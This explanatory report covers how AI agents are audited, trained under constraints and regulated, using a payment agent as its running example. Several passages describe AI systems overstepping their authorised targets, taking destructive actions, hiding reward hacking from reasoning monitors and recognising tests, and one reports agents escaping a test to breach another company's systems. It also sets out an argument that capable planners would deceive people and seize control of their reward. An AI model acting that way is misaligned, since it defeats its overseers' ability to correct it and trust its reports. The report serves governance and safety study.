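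Critics doubt that these conditions are enough to protect independence. In Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, predicts that embedded auditors will befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Commercial ties are a more familiar problem. Goyal and colleagues cite Anthropic's September partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. Whether it meets the forum's first condition depends on how much other business the two companies do.

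Confidentiality is a problem for evaluators as well as developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep their test sets private. This may be difficult for an evaluator working on the company's computers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a compromise in which secure hardware releases selected measurements of a model's internals without exposing its weights.

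More access also doesn't establish what a result means. Brookings, a think tank, makes this objection in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what each one measured and which claims the measurement supports. An embedded team with full access to training records, for example, still wouldn't have the payment agent's violation rate.

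Embedded evaluators may even be badly placed to measure how a model normally behaves. Krywko reports that the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people they took for AI-company employees. An audit of a public product should therefore still use some anonymous customer accounts.

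Follow-through on these promises has been uneven. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

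There may also be too few people able to carry out audits. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that doubts persist about the science of evaluation as well as about independence, and Singer and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its supply of evaluators. The shortage is least severe for narrow behavioural rules. Austin's school officials lacked the AI expertise of Waymo's engineers, but they could recognise a car passing a stopped bus.

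## Training systems to keep constraints

When an audit finds that a payment agent skips approval, its developer can train it to wait for approval, or the company running it can block unapproved payments outside the model. Training changes how often the agent attempts unapproved payments, while a block stops them regardless of what the agent has learned.

### Reward under a limit

A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical description of a multi-step task. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and the action. For the payment agent, the state can be the whole session so far, so it includes whether a manager has approved the invoice. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model's weights determine its policy.

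A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, which the developer tracks separately from the reward. If J_R(π) is the expected reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected cost and d the limit, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

If the cost is 1 for a session that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, J_C is the violation rate, and d = 0.01 limits violations to 1% of sessions. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses yes/no costs for this reason.

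A common way to solve the problem is to put a price on the cost, called a multiplier and written λ. Training maximises J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). After each round, a program updates the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + s × (J_C(π) − d)),

where s sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the violation rate exceeds the limit and falls when the rate is below it. Suppose skipping approval earns the payment agent one extra point per session, the limit is 1%, s is 0.5 and the multiplier starts at zero. Training might go like this:

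| Round | Sessions that break the rule | Change in multiplier | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 81% | +0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 81% | +0.40 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 41% | +0.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1% | 0 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 0% | −0.005 | 1.395 |

After round 3, a breach loses 1.2 points and gains only one, so training starts to favour waiting for approval. If the violation rate stays at zero, the multiplier takes about 80 more rounds to fall below 1, and then skipping approval gives a net gain again.

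A developer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each breach, but would have to guess its size. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots to follow instructions safely, points out that training with a fixed penalty can still favour high-reward runs that exceed the safety limit. For example, a five-point penalty would still leave a net gain in sessions where skipping approval earns ten points. A multiplier, by contrast, keeps rising until the violation rate falls.

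The multiplier method allows an agent to break a constraint up to a set limit. In a simple grid game, Girgis and colleagues set a 1% limit on stepping into lava, and the agent's rate rose towards that limit during training because taking the risk helped it reach its goal. A developer who has to show an auditor a rate below 0.1% should therefore set the training limit lower than 0.1%.

Training may also fail to keep breaches within the intended limit. Girgis and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path, with a separate 1% limit on each of three kinds of breach. The table shows the share of difficult test scenes without a breach. The "all-or-nothing" model received no reward for a scene if it committed any breach.

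| Requirement | Before this training | All-or-nothing reward | Adjusted multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision that was the car's fault | 95.3% | 89.7% | 95.7% |
| Stays on the drivable area | 78.9% | 80.0% | 92.8% |
| Drives in the correct direction | 97.8% | 94.7% | 98.9% |

The multipliers worked better than the all-or-nothing reward, probably because a model that gets zero for every flawed attempt can't learn which attempts were less bad. But none of the three results reached 99%, and they fell to between 83% and 90% on artificial scenes where the car had to correct an earlier error.

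Very low limits on how often a model may break a rule are also hard to train for. Girgis and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If the model breaks a rule in 0.1% of attempts and each group contains eight attempts, about 99% of groups contain no violations and so provide no training signal about the rule. The developer therefore has to concentrate on situations where violations are likely, as an auditor does when searching for them.

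*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also objects on theoretical grounds, arguing that the usual guarantee for the multiplier method holds only for an average over the policies that training produces, and nobody can usefully average the weights of a large model. The developer releases one version, which may be worse than the average. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost exceeds the limit, but this too controls only an average, taken over responses, so it can't guarantee that any single response stays within the limit.

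### Limits on the average and limits on each session

If a developer's training constraint counts every breach, it limits the average number of breaches per session rather than the share of sessions with a breach. Suppose two payment agents each commit 100 breaches in 1,000 sessions, an average of 0.1 per session. If one breaks the rule once in each of 100 sessions and the other breaks it ten times in each of ten sessions, the share of sessions with a breach is 10% for the first agent and 1% for the second.

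| Limit | One breach in 100 sessions each | Ten breaches in 10 sessions each |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 breaches per session on average | Met | Met |
| At most 2% of sessions contain a breach | Not met (10%) | Met (1%) |
| No session contains more than one breach | Met | Not met |
| No session contains any breach | Not met | Not met |

Limiting the average number of breaches per session also limits the violation rate, because every session with a breach adds at least one to the count. Holding the average to 0.02 would guarantee a violation rate of at most 2%, but it would also rule out the second agent, whose violation rate is only 1%. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for robots too, a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of an unsafe run, but the two aren't equivalent.

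The strictest version requires every run to stay within the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

P(total cost of the run ≤ ξ) = 1,

where ξ is the most that any run may cost. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares this with a limit on the average in a game where an agent can repeatedly take one point of reward along with one unit of damage, or stop. If no run may exceed five units, the best policy takes exactly five and stops. If the average may not exceed five, the policy the paper describes continues with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn five points on average, but under the second, about a third of runs end with more than five units of damage and 13% with more than ten.

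A developer can also set a limit for every state, such as "in any session where the manager hasn't replied, the chance of paying is below 0.1%". Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this requires a separate multiplier for each state, so a neural network has to estimate the multipliers. Adjusting that network in the usual way makes training oscillate severely, so they add a further penalty, which steadies it.

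Mestres and colleagues train directly on the probability that a whole run is safe. They prove that, with high probability, any excess over the limit during training stays below a bound that depends on the number of runs and on systematic errors in the estimates. The method worked on a humanoid robot and a small drone, although those experiments didn't satisfy all the theorem's assumptions. The proof requires a number of runs before each update that grows at least in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters, other things being equal. This makes the guarantee impractical for a language model with billions of weights.

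### RLVP: penalising the breach and keeping the reward

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, apply constrained training to language-model agents whose rules concern the steps they take. Li works at Pine AI, a company whose agent makes phone calls for customers. Such an agent might have to pass a bank's identity check before discussing an account, and training that rewards only a resolved dispute gives it no reason to do so. For the payment agent, RLVP would work as follows:

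1. The agent attempts the same task several times, for example paying a $14,000 invoice.
2. A rule engine, which is an ordinary program, checks each action against the state just before it.
3. If the agent pays without approval, the program attaches a penalty to the text that made up that action.
4. If the agent obtains the required approval, the program attaches a credit to that action.
5. The agent still receives the ordinary reward for completing the task.
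6. Training rescales the task rewards and the rule scores separately, adds them, and makes the higher-scoring conduct more likely.

Developers also show the model a few scripted examples of compliance at the start, and phase out the penalties and credits once it complies reliably.

The rule scores matter most when every attempt earns the same task reward. Suppose the agent pays the invoice in all four attempts but gets approval in only two. The task reward is 1 every time, so no attempt scores above or below the group's average, and training on the task reward alone changes nothing. If getting approval earns one point and skipping it loses one, the rule scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and training reinforces getting approval. Unlike the multiplier method, RLVP uses a fixed penalty and doesn't let a developer set a target violation rate, such as 1%.

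In controlled system-administration and customer-service tasks, models trained only on the task reward broke the rules in nearly every run, while models trained with RLVP broke them in almost none and still completed most tasks. The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One rule, to verify a precondition before acting, has the same form as the payment rule. The test tasks were new but came from the same pool as the training tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that models learned to follow rules in general.

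Li and Shi also tested a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a real computer system. Destructive commands, such as deleting a database, counted as violations. RLVP reduced violations from an average of 3.71 to 0.66 per episode (one run of a task). Task success was 9.7% with RLVP and 12.2% without, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. The RLVP model issued about three times as many productive commands, so it didn't avoid harm by doing less. But both models failed most tasks, so the penalty might still reduce success in a more capable agent. Because 0.66 is an average count, up to 66% of episodes could have contained a violation.

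Penalising violations without rewarding success can stop a model from doing its task. When Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model only with penalties for invalid steps in mathematical proofs, its success rate fell to almost zero in all three training runs. The easiest way to avoid a penalty was to stop attempting proofs. A payment agent trained this way could comply perfectly by never paying a large invoice.

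An agent also can't learn a step from a credit if it never tries that step. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. It never did this, even when its instructions stated the rule. It therefore never earned the credit, and every method based on rewards alone failed. After a single scripted demonstration, the agent learned to complete the task every time.

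RLVP depends on rules that a program can check. On an airline customer-service benchmark, the hard part was often working out which permitted change the customer wanted. Training with rules taken from the airline's policy never produced a better average result than training on the task reward alone. Li and Shi also replaced the rule engine with a copy of the model, which they used to judge compliance. The judge caught every breach and only 6% of its flags were wrong, yet the model trained on its verdicts still committed 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks. With the rule engine, violations fell to 0.38 and average success was 33%, but success varied so much that perhaps only one of the three training runs learned the task.

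### Larger models, new rules and longer tasks

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used rules that a program can check to train GPT-5-Mini, a commercial model, to follow the instruction hierarchy. Under this hierarchy, instructions from the company running a product outrank those from its user, and both outrank text that a tool returns. A typical rule was "never reveal this PIN". During training, a second model wrote user messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested them, and revised them when they failed. A short program then scored GPT-5-Mini's final reply.

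The gains carried over to attacks and tasks that were not in the training set. Across 16 benchmarks, the average share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranking rule rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted to the model's replies, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so nearly one attack in eight still succeeded. On one test of conflicts between OpenAI's instructions and a product developer's, the score stayed at 86%.

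Refusing everything is equivalent to RLVP's collapse into inaction. Guo and colleagues countered it by including harmless requests that looked forbidden and counting refusals of them as failures. On a separate test for unnecessary refusals, the model's score hardly changed, from 91% to 90%. The model became slightly less useful in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

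This is good evidence that a model can learn to follow rules it hasn't seen before, but the training rules applied only to single replies. The payment rule requires the agent to remember, perhaps hours later, whether anyone approved an invoice. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that most research on training agents tests them on tasks similar to those they were trained on, which leaves it uncertain whether the training transfers to unfamiliar environments.

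Long runs pose a separate problem because agents sometimes overlook rules they received much earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember made a model follow its instructions for longer. The report gives no figures for this improvement.

Developers can also train against one particular breach. OpenAI's coding models tended to take destructive actions when they came across changes a user had made during a task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. It also added instructions to the product telling the model to ask about such conflicts, which may account for part of any improvement there.

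Results from more recent models suggest that developers can make large improvements. OpenAI reports that in a test that gave agents a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes at several stages, from the choice of training text to the scoring of the model's attempts, so the results don't show how much constrained training contributed. Astra also often recognises tests, so its rate of going beyond the authorised target in ordinary use may be above zero.

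### Limits enforced outside the model

A filter outside the model can enforce some rules without any training. If the bank's interface rejects every transfer above $10,000 that lacks a valid approval code, the agent can't make transfers that large without approval, as long as it has no other way to move money and can't create a code itself. Coding agents work under similar limits. By default, GPT-5.3-Codex runs without network access and can edit files only in the user's current project, though users can relax both restrictions.

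A filter has to check more than the name of the tool. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) builds tests for such filters in which every violation involves a tool the agent may use, so whether a call is permitted depends on its details, the data it touches and what happened before. To enforce the payment rule, the filter must check the amount, the invoice and whether someone has approved it. It also needs a running total for each invoice to catch split payments.

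Blocking an action doesn't help when the breach is an omission. For the chatbot's three-hour reminder, an operator can program a timer that displays the message, without retraining the model. Longer procedures need step-by-step guidance. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns a company's policy into a map of required steps. After each message from the customer, a second model checks where the agent is on the map and gives it the next step. In simulated airline, retail and telecoms customer service, an agent running GPT-5.4 completed 62% of tasks correctly in all four attempts, up from 42% without this guidance. The largest gain, from 19% to 61%, was in telecoms, where the procedures are most structured.

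Mestres and colleagues note that a filter can guarantee safety without teaching the agent to do its task well within the limits. A payment agent trained without the filter might keep resubmitting a blocked transfer instead of asking the manager. Developers can include the filter in training to avoid this. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a set of simulated clinical tasks, tests a method that removes forbidden actions from the model's options during training and uses multipliers for the remaining constraints.

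A filter for rules about tone, such as the ban on excessive flattery, would itself need a model, which would make mistakes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training as the main way to prevent misconduct and monitoring as an additional layer. If the payment agent attempted an unapproved transfer in 1% of sessions and a filter missed 1% of those attempts, unapproved transfers would go through in one in 10,000 sessions, provided the two kinds of failure were independent.

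Tenten's developer site gives results from OpenAI's test of agents operating a computer, with and without an outside check called Auto-Review.

| Model | Unintended behaviour without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The check removed about 80% of Sol's unintended behaviour but only 25% of Astra's. If it had worked as well on Astra as on Sol, Astra's rate would have fallen to about 0.5%. The failures that remained in Astra, the better-behaved model, seem to have been harder for the check to catch. Multiplying Astra's failure rate by the check's failure rate on Sol would therefore have made the combined system look almost four times safer than it was.

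## Whether a rule that can be trained can also be enforced

A regulator can enforce a rule about AI conduct only if someone outside the company can tell when a system breaks it. This is separate from whether developers can train a system to follow the rule. A developer may train a system to follow a rule without being able to prove that it does, and an auditor may easily find breaches that no developer knows how to prevent.

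### Four combinations

| | Outsiders can check compliance | Outsiders can't check it from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable | Get approval before a large payment | Have no concealed objective (possibly trainable) |
| Hard to train | Keep an instruction throughout a very long task | Cause no rare, delayed harm |

A rule that payments need approval is easy to both train and enforce, because a program can penalise unapproved transfers during training and an auditor can find any that occur in deployment in a log or on a bank statement.

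Now suppose a developer wants to make sure the payment agent has no hidden goal of favouring one supplier. Training might achieve this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and a developer who found the pressure behind a hidden goal could try to remove that pressure. But a system with a hidden goal can behave exactly like one without it in every test, so the developer could eliminate the goal and still have no behavioural proof to show a regulator.

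On long tasks, by contrast, a rule can be easy to check but hard to train. Suppose a user starts a 2,000-step bookkeeping job by telling an agent never to email a particular supplier. A script can search the log for such emails in seconds. Training the agent to comply is harder because small error rates build up. If the agent has a 99.9% chance of following the instruction at each step, independently of the others, it will finish without a breach only 14% of the time. To finish without a breach 99% of the time, it could fail at only about one step in 200,000. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites the Vending-Bench benchmark, in which agents failed to behave consistently over long periods. OpenAI has since reported that training helps its models remember instructions for longer, so this difficulty may not last.

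Developers cannot currently train an AI system to obey a ban on rare, delayed harm, and auditors cannot check whether it does. Suppose one in 100,000 of a coding agent's changes causes a serious outage 18 months later. The developer would have to wait 18 months to learn which training attempts to penalise, and hardly any batch would contain a harmful attempt. An auditor would have to follow about 300,000 changes for 18 months, and find that none caused such an outage, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000. Developers can train an agent to follow a narrower rule, such as "a person must review every change to the login system", and auditors can check that it does, but the agent could follow this rule and still cause the outage.

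### One rule for the developer and the auditor

A rule that can be trained can be easier to enforce. To penalise breaches automatically, a developer needs a program that checks the agent's actions against the rule. An auditor needs much the same program, so the rule engine that Li and Shi used in training could also monitor logs. If a regulator obtained the program early, it could settle most disputes with the developer about the rule's meaning before the audit.

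Li and Shi also observe that real environments make bad moves easy to detect but provide no way to certify that an agent is making progress. Prohibitions therefore suit both training and auditing better than broad duties. For example, a program can detect an unapproved transfer much more reliably than it can determine whether an agent is "acting in the customer's interest".

The argument works only if the auditor can see the same events as the developer's program. In a simulated training task, the simulation determines whether the manager approved a payment, so the program can check this directly. With a real log, a labeller has to interpret the manager's message.

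If training and the audit use the same program, both will also miss anything it overlooks, such as split payments. An auditor should therefore write a separate version from the rule's text and examine every trajectory on which the two programs disagree.

### Training to the test

A developer can train a system on any test that an auditor publishes. Suppose an auditor publishes 500 payment scenarios and the developer trains the agent until it waits for approval in all of them. The auditor can't tell from the perfect score whether the agent learned the rule or something specific to those scenarios, such as the suppliers' names.

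The auditor can publish the rule and some examples, keep other tests private, and write new situations for each audit. Private tests become less useful once they are used, because the company can record every message the auditor sends. The auditor should therefore retire each test after use, and can then publish it so that others can check the work.

Training on published tests may teach the agent the rule itself if the scenarios are varied enough, much as OpenAI's training of GPT-5-Mini carried over to attacks it hadn't seen. An auditor can check whether the agent has learned the rule by testing it in new situations.

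### Training away the evidence

A developer can also train a system against a monitor by penalising whatever the monitor flags. This is risky when the monitor detects a sign of misconduct rather than the misconduct itself, because the system can avoid the penalty by removing the sign while continuing the misconduct.

Suppose the payment agent skips approval in 10% of sessions and admits it in its written reasoning in 90% of those. A monitor that reads the reasoning flags 9% of sessions. After training against this monitor, the agent might still skip approval in 10% of sessions but admit it in only 20% of those. The monitor would then flag 2% of sessions, and the company could report a large improvement even though its bank statements would show as many unapproved payments as before. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a similar finding from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security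 Report* (2026): in a small training run, pressure on a model's written reasoning made it mention reward hacking less often, while signs of the hacking became more common.

One remedy is to penalise the transfer itself, which the agent can't hide from the bank. Another is to leave some evidence out of training, for example by training on tool calls and using the written reasoning only for checking. The developer then loses a useful training signal, and an auditor without training records can't confirm that the developer kept the reasoning out of training. The auditor is safer using evidence the developer never had, such as the bank's own records or a private monitor.

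Evidence left out of training can still lose its value if the developer uses it to choose which version to release, because one of many flawed versions may pass the final check by luck. The developer should report how many versions it checked.

### The argument for not building systems that nobody can test

All these replies assume that someone can safely run a test and learn something from it. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that for some future systems this will be false. Their article in *Science*, whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, concerns long-term planning agents. These are programs designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long period. The argument runs as follows:

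1. A sufficiently capable long-term planner will find and choose actions that serve its goal very effectively, including actions nobody intended.
2. If the goal is to maximise reward, people who can withhold the reward stand in the way. People who can switch an agent off are an obstacle to almost any other long-term goal.
3. Such an agent therefore has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the opportunity.
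4. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape is unsafe, because the agent might take it.
5. A test that gives it a fake opportunity is safe, but a capable enough agent may recognise the test and behave well until its release.
6. No test of such an agent is therefore both safe and reliable.
7. Nobody has another adequate way to show that such an agent is safe.
8. Developers shouldn't build an agent that could escape human control unless someone can show that it is safe.

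Cohen and colleagues conclude that the law should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their argument gives a reason to expect a hidden flaw in such planners, whereas the argument from identical behaviour shows only that a well-behaved system could have one.

Cohen defended the reasoning about incentives in a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast, drawing on earlier work with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. That work assumes that the agent:

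- forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do
- gathers information when it is worth the cost
- doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with the source of its reward would pay off
- can experiment with that source without extreme cost.

Suppose an agent gets a point whenever a supervisor presses a button after a correct payment. Its experience fits two hypotheses equally well: correct payments earn points, or button presses do. If it tests them by pressing the button itself, it learns that it can earn points without the payments or the supervisor. Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to then take over the button and keep people away from it, if it can.

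### Objections to the argument

One objection is that testers could deceive the agent with a convincing simulation. Cohen replied in the interview that this might work for years and produce hundreds of reassuring papers, but none of them would apply to the first agent that saw through the deception. Recent models' ability to recognise tests partly supports this reply. However, a model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour, so the claim that an agent would behave well until its release needs separate evidence. Researchers can study how today's models behave when they recognise a test, but the argument concerns more capable models, for which the decisive experiment might be unsafe, so the claim is hard to confirm or refute.

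A ban would also stop some harmless systems. Cohen accepts this, saying that some long-term planners would be safe, even magnificent, but that nobody yet knows how to identify or build them. Cohen would exempt systems trained with too little computing power to be dangerous, and systems that purely imitate people. In 2024, Cohen said that language models were technically reinforcement learners but owed their strength to imitating human text. Developers increasingly use post-training to improve capability, so the exemption for imitators may now cover less than it seemed to then.

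Some designs might avoid the dangerous incentive. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and whose objective is only to maximize the reward it receives before the door opens. Nothing it does to the outside world can affect that reward, so it has no incentive to seek power there. But such an agent can't interact rapidly with the economy, so the design wouldn't work for a payment agent.

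*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and others, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world from observations without pursuing goals. It could also act as a guardrail for other systems. The proposal would avoid the need to test a powerful planner, but someone would still have to verify that the Scientist AI had no goals of its own.

### Limits on autonomy and agency

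In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) shares the concern about long-term planners but objects to identifying them by the amount of computation used in training. Much of an agent's planning ability can come from computation during use, such as searching through many possible plans before acting. Limits on that computation would be hard to apply, because agents can store and reuse earlier results, work in parallel or continue learning.

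Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person's involvement. The simplest version of the rule allows sequences of T actions once there is good evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. A developer would submit three things to a regulator, shown here for the payment agent.

| Submission | Example |
|---|---|
| The actions the agent may take alone | Read an invoice, request approval, make an approved transfer |
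| The longest run without a person | 50 tool calls |
| Evidence that shorter runs are safe | Test results and records of runs of up to 49 calls |

At the limit, the agent would stop or continue under careful supervision, and developers who broke the rules would face penalties.

The limit appeals to an auditor mainly because it is itself a behavioural constraint. A script can count the calls in a log but can't find a hidden goal. The count is meaningful only if people agree on what to count, since a single call might run a program that does a thousand things. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that work together by chance.

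Human checks also take time. An agent that makes 10,000 calls a day, with a limit of 50 calls between checks, would need 200 checks a day, or nearly seven hours of work at two minutes each.

The safety evidence is the weakest part of the proposal. Osogami warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a predetermined date, but such an agent would also produce a clean record of 49-step runs until then. The limit restricts what an agent can do between checks but does not show that the agent is safe.

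Other proposals classify agents by more than run length. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades them on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and "efficacy", the power to affect an environment. The autonomy scale runs from complete dependence on a person to no oversight. The efficacy scale combines the size of an agent's impact with whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on physical objects. The payment agent is hard to place on the efficacy scale because it moves real money without going through a person or acting on a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scale as initial guidance that needs refinement.

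Boddy and Joseph divide agency into rigid preferences, independent operation and persistence with goals, and propose "sliders" that measure and adjust each one through the model's internal activity. Regulators could then set limits for each industry, as well as an absolute ceiling. The proposal still needs experimental testing, and an auditor with only black-box access couldn't check where a company had set the sliders. Lie detectors built on similar internal readings did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, so agency readings might also fail in new situations.

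*Mind The Gap* (2026) rejects a single scale of autonomy. It argues that a chatbot that only produces text differs in kind from an agent that can call outside software, and that regulators should audit which functions and interfaces the developer lets the system use. This is good advice for the payment agent, since removing its transfer tool would prevent more harm than lowering its official autonomy level. But two agents with the same tools can still differ in how long they run unsupervised, so a regulator may reasonably limit both the tools and the unsupervised running time.

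### What a regulator can require when verification is weak

Logging is the least restrictive requirement. With complete logs, investigators can apply a new rule to old conduct and trace harm that nobody anticipated. But logs have to last longer than the harm takes to appear. Logs kept only for the EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems would no longer cover a faulty change that causes an outage 18 months later. Logs also don't prevent the first instance of harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervision after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage risk when AI acts autonomously.

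External limits can reduce harm even if nobody knows what the system is trying to do. Suppose the payment agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to $50,000 a day, and the bank holds each transfer for 24 hours. If the agent secretly favoured one supplier, it could misdirect at most $50,000 a day, and staff would have a day to cancel each payment. An auditor can test these limits by attempting a forbidden transfer.

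Companies may loosen such limits over time. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes financial firms that gradually relax confirmation requirements, until an agent has high-risk powers but only the controls of a cautious pilot project. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats how much autonomy an organisation allows an agent as a separate question from what the agent can do. A regulator could require a named person to approve each increase in autonomy. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) would make each increase depend on demonstrated reliability. This is sensible for ordinary errors but not for concealed objectives, because an agent hiding its objectives until it had more freedom would also build up a good record.

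Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm that regulators can't test for. According to Reed and colleagues, legal responsibility for agents and machines usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the risk and taken precautions. But an autonomous system's conduct may be unforeseeable, and knowledge of its risks is often scattered among the model's developer, the firm that adapts it and the business that uses it. Reed and colleagues suggest keeping the regulated business primarily responsible while giving the others a share that reflects their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. A legislature could also impose strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

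Even strict liability is weak against very large harms. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but a company worth $50 million can lose at most that, so its expected loss is $50,000. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 million to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance, which Boddy and Joseph propose to price by measured agency, would narrow this gap up to the insured amount, but no payment could compensate for a catastrophe on the scale that concerns Cohen and colleagues.

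A regulator can also refuse deployment until the developer provides adequate evidence. Reed and colleagues note that rules for AI controlling physical processes tend to require testing and certification before use. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what is in effect a driving test for self-driving vehicles. But refusing deployment does not prevent harm during development. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems after escaping from a test, before the question of public release arose. Because of this risk, Cohen and colleagues would restrict building the most capable planners as well as using them.

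For less dangerous systems, a regulator can refuse particular powers and allow the rest of the product. The payment agent could read invoices, find errors and prepare transfers, but a person would send the money.
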